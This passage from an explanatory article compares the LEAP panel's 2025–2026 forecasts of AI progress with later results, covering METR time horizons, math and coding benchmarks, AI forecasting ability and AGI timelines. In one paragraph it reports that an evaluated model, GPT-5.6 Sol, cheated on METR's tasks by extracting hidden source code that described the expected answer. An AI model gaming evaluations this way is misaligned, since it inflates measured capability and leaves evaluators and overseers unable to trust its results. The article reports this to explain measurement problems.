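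The gap was much wider on some questions. The public's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by 2030 was 50%, compared with 75% for experts. Only 6% of the public expected a score of at least 90%, compared with 23% of experts. But the public, experts and superforecasters gave largely similar probabilities for all three dates on the Millennium Prize Problems.

The public expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, more than the experts' 1.6%, but only 15% in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. This is likely because experts gave more weight to the years a drug spends in trials.

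The public was also more optimistic on the scenario question, with an average of 26% for rapid progress, compared with the experts' 23%. Members of the public with no firm view may have divided the vote roughly evenly among the three scenarios, which would pull the public's average towards a third. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the public also gave rapid progress a higher average probability than either expert group in the economics study. The public wasn't more optimistic about AI in general, however. It saw a 22% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while experts saw a 32% chance.

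Superforecasters were closer to the experts. The two groups did not differ significantly in 69% of forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The average Cliff's delta was 0.098, which means that if you paired an expert with a superforecaster at random, the expert's forecast would be higher about 55% of the time. One of the largest gaps was over self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were higher on drugs in 2040, forecasting 45% compared with the experts' 25%.

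The 69% figure overstates the agreement. There were far fewer superforecasters than members of the public, so a gap between experts and superforecasters had to be larger to be statistically significant. For drug sales in 2027, for example, a delta of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters was not significant at the 5% level, while a delta of 0.09 between experts and the public was.

Superforecasters differed widely in their forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. The median expert forecast was 33%, but this doesn't show that superforecasters were more optimistic overall, because the 60% figure describes only their most optimistic quarter.

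### Whether an expert's profession matters

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that profession explains much of the disagreement among experts, although economists have a reputation for doubting fast AI progress and people at AI companies for expecting it. They compared the four professions two at a time on each of the 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of them, or 7.8%. They judged this to be similar to the roughly 20 that chance alone would produce at a 5% threshold.

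The excess of 12 is hard to interpret. Many of the comparisons use the same people's answers to the same question for different dates, so a single difference, whether real or due to chance, can be counted several times.

The groups were also small. Wave 2 had 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With 60 people in each group, a gap as large as the average gap between experts and the public would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that small groups make differences harder to detect.

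But if gaps that wide were normal between professions, about a third of the 408 comparisons should have been statistically significant, and only 8% were. So the professions probably differ less from each other than experts do from the public, though real differences on a few questions could easily have gone undetected.

Karger and colleagues similarly found, in their separate sample, that economic forecasts differed much more within groups than between them. In the February 2026 LEAP wave, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, slightly below the 23% from industry staff and policy researchers but above the 15% from computer scientists, which doesn't fit the stereotype of the sceptical economist.

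## New forecasts in 2026, and how the 2025 forecasts have fared

In 2026, FRI asked the panel how long a task AI would be able to complete, when AI would forecast as well as superforecasters, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. By then, some of the 2025 questions had at least provisional answers, and AI had mostly done better than the median expert expected.

### Long software tasks

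Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on METR's time horizon, a measure that rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system an 80% chance of success.

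A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. It doesn't mean that AI can replace three hours of an employee's day. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can check. The human testers start with no knowledge of the project, like a new contractor, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

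The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. With *h* for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

which equals 80% when *t* is a quarter of *h*. Real curves can be flatter than this. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Yet when Wave 8 opened, the best 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, at most an eighth as long.

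The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts:

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Together, the experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2, but the median expert expected this to take at least three years, so each doubling would take almost two and a half years or more. Medians from two questions don't have to describe any one person's view, but horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, by Cotra's account, and had shown no sign of slowing.

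On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast, with more than seven months left in the year. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating then made time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

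METR's latest measurements, from 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that week, about 40 hours, is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours on the simple curve above, but 5 hours or less if the gap between the two horizons is as wide as it was for Opus 4.6. As a LEAP panelist, Todd had forecast an 80% horizon between these figures, six hours, by the end of 2026, and judged in October that this was on track (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). At the current pace, AI will probably reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by the middle of 2027, if it hasn't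 already.

### General intelligence and AI's impact by 2040

Experts were much more cautious about general ability. For Wave 8, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year that would happen.

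Experts gave this a median chance of 80%. If it does happen, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's view of the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer and can run a film studio. In February 2026, the median expert gave that scenario a 20% chance by the end of 2030. About two months later, experts gave agreed AGI about the same chance by a date nine years later. The AGI question's strict wording explains some of this, since AI might do everything in the rapid scenario and still fall short in a few occupations, and a majority of the panel might take years to agree. But the experts may also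 have given later dates because FRI asked for a year, whereas the scenario question asked them to divide 100% between three outcomes. FRI also asked in Wave 8 when the rapid scenario would arrive, but left the answers out of its published highlights.

In Wave 8, FRI also repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. It asked about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, is a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

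About 74% of the experts changed their earlier answers by no more than one point. Of the rest, 15% raised their answers and 11% lowered them. The experts now agree more on the most likely outcome, with 53% choosing the level of electricity, up from 38%. Overall, their answers changed little for a period in which AI beat so many short-term forecasts. That may still be reasonable, because an expert can be surprised by a test score and still doubt that AI will transform society by 2040.

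### AI as a forecaster

For Wave 5, published in February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Superforecasters gave the earliest date partly because they thought the test was easy to win. Many of its questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where an AI can look up and process more figures than a person. FRI also tests several systems every two weeks, so one of them might pass the mark by luck. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and today's AI systems face different questions, so FRI has to adjust both sets of scores for difficulty to compare them. But one superforecaster thought the last bit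 of improvement would be extremely hard for AI, because it requires knowing when not to be confident.

By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one the institute measured would appear by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

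A test can miss a real difference, but Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Those questions often concern one-off events that require judgement. In February, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate on them than the nearest AI.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected that the July result compared improving AI systems with people who last took part two years earlier. FRI acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people who are still competing. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question,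 down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and far too little to be statistically significant. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

This is fairly convincing evidence of parity, at least for conventional forecasting questions. But LEAP's question requires AI to beat the benchmark, and FRI says the evidence fits parity better than outperformance. Even so, AI came close well before 2028, the earliest of the three medians.

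In the next two waves, panelists assumed different levels of AI progress and estimated the risks (Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and the benefits (Wave 10). Neither wave added new capability forecasts.

### The 2025 forecasts beside events

AI has already reached or nearly reached three test scores that the median expert forecast for the end of 2030.

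| Question | Median expert forecast in 2025 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2030 | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Average of four tests for closed models, 2030 | 70% | At least 69.8% by November 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% chance | Two solved with AI by November 2026 |

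The first FrontierMath score comes from Epoch AI and the second from Todd. The 2025 forecasts held up reasonably well, since the typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41% and the actual score was 40.7%. But the September 2026 score is already above the 93% that the typical expert gave as a high value for 2030. The official answer could still be lower if FRI uses the uncorrected version of the test from April 2025.

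AI models reached the experts' median 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a score of 33%, even sooner. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got that score soon afterwards. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of that month, which would be eight problems out of 15.

The test exaggerates the jump, though. A reader who commented on FRI's post said that the four earlier models that had solved one problem each had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total. An expert who looked only at the best single score, about 7%, would have missed how close the field was to 20%.

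For FRI's four-test average, the best known scores are 94% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and, from the end of 2025, 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if nobody had improved on the 8.3% that a closed model scored on Tier 4 in September 2025, the average would be

(94 + 95.8 + 80.9 + 8.3) / 4 ≈ 69.8%

One more point on Tier 4 is enough to raise the average to the experts' forecast for 2030. The calculation uses old scores for two of the four tests, so the true average is probably well above that.

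The largest surprise was in mathematics research. Todd reports that AI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. At the historical rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of two or more within 15 months was about 0.1%.

This doesn't settle LEAP's question, since a "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Institute. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so the forecasters who expected the institute to be slow could still be right about 2027. If the answer is "yes" by 2027, the median expert forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

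One event can't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The panel also did better than many of its peers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. LEAP's experts gave it a 60% chance by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave it only 7% by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, might be very different from having a new idea.

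### Do forecasters usually expect too little?

Forecasters made similar errors in an earlier FRI tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 to forecast long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress on the three AI tests in the study: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

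Todd reaches a similar conclusion in a comparison covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the comparison isn't neutral. But it includes Todd's own five formal forecasts, of which three fell within Todd's stated range and two were much too low. It also extends beyond benchmarks to AI use at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

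Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure which pace would last. Todd's estimates were often halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. Todd also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and similar progress may later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

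Not all forecasts for 2025 were too low, however. At the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast year-end test scores, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The median forecasts were close for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual).

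Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those with later dates were, if anything, slightly more accurate, so expecting fast progress in general does not seem to explain why the group did well. The survey's background figures help explain why they beat LEAP's experts on FrontierMath. AI Digest's survey cited a score of 24%, while FRI gave its panel 19%, so the two groups' starting figures already differed by five points, compared with nine points between their median forecasts.

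The survey also covers only one year, which came before most of the surprises in the table above. Cotra finished third in it, then forecast in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The 95% range around that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence by itself, but the working-week time horizon in METR's November results suggests that Cotra was right to doubt the forecast.

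The misses in 2026 should not count as separate failures. A model that gets better at reasoning will usually score higher on mathematics, programming and puzzles at once, so a forecaster who underestimates that one trend will be wrong on every test. The misses are good evidence that the panel expected too little progress on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about what else AI might do by 2030.

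### Work that is harder to check

Models were much less impressive on the research tasks in METR's November tests that depend on judgement. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but rewarding it for choosing a good research question is harder, especially if nobody will know for months whether the choice was good.

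Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave its own staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its general index of AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

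The tasks AI can handle in real work may be much shorter than METR's time horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own work. The METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks could handle only about 15 minutes of ordinary research work. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from each model's score on Epoch AI's index, which could account for some of the difference.

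LEAP's three scenarios all require AI to be about as reliable as a human professional. A model that completes week-long software tasks half of the time is some way towards the moderate scenario, in which AI does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days. But it is still much less reliable than a professional freelancer.
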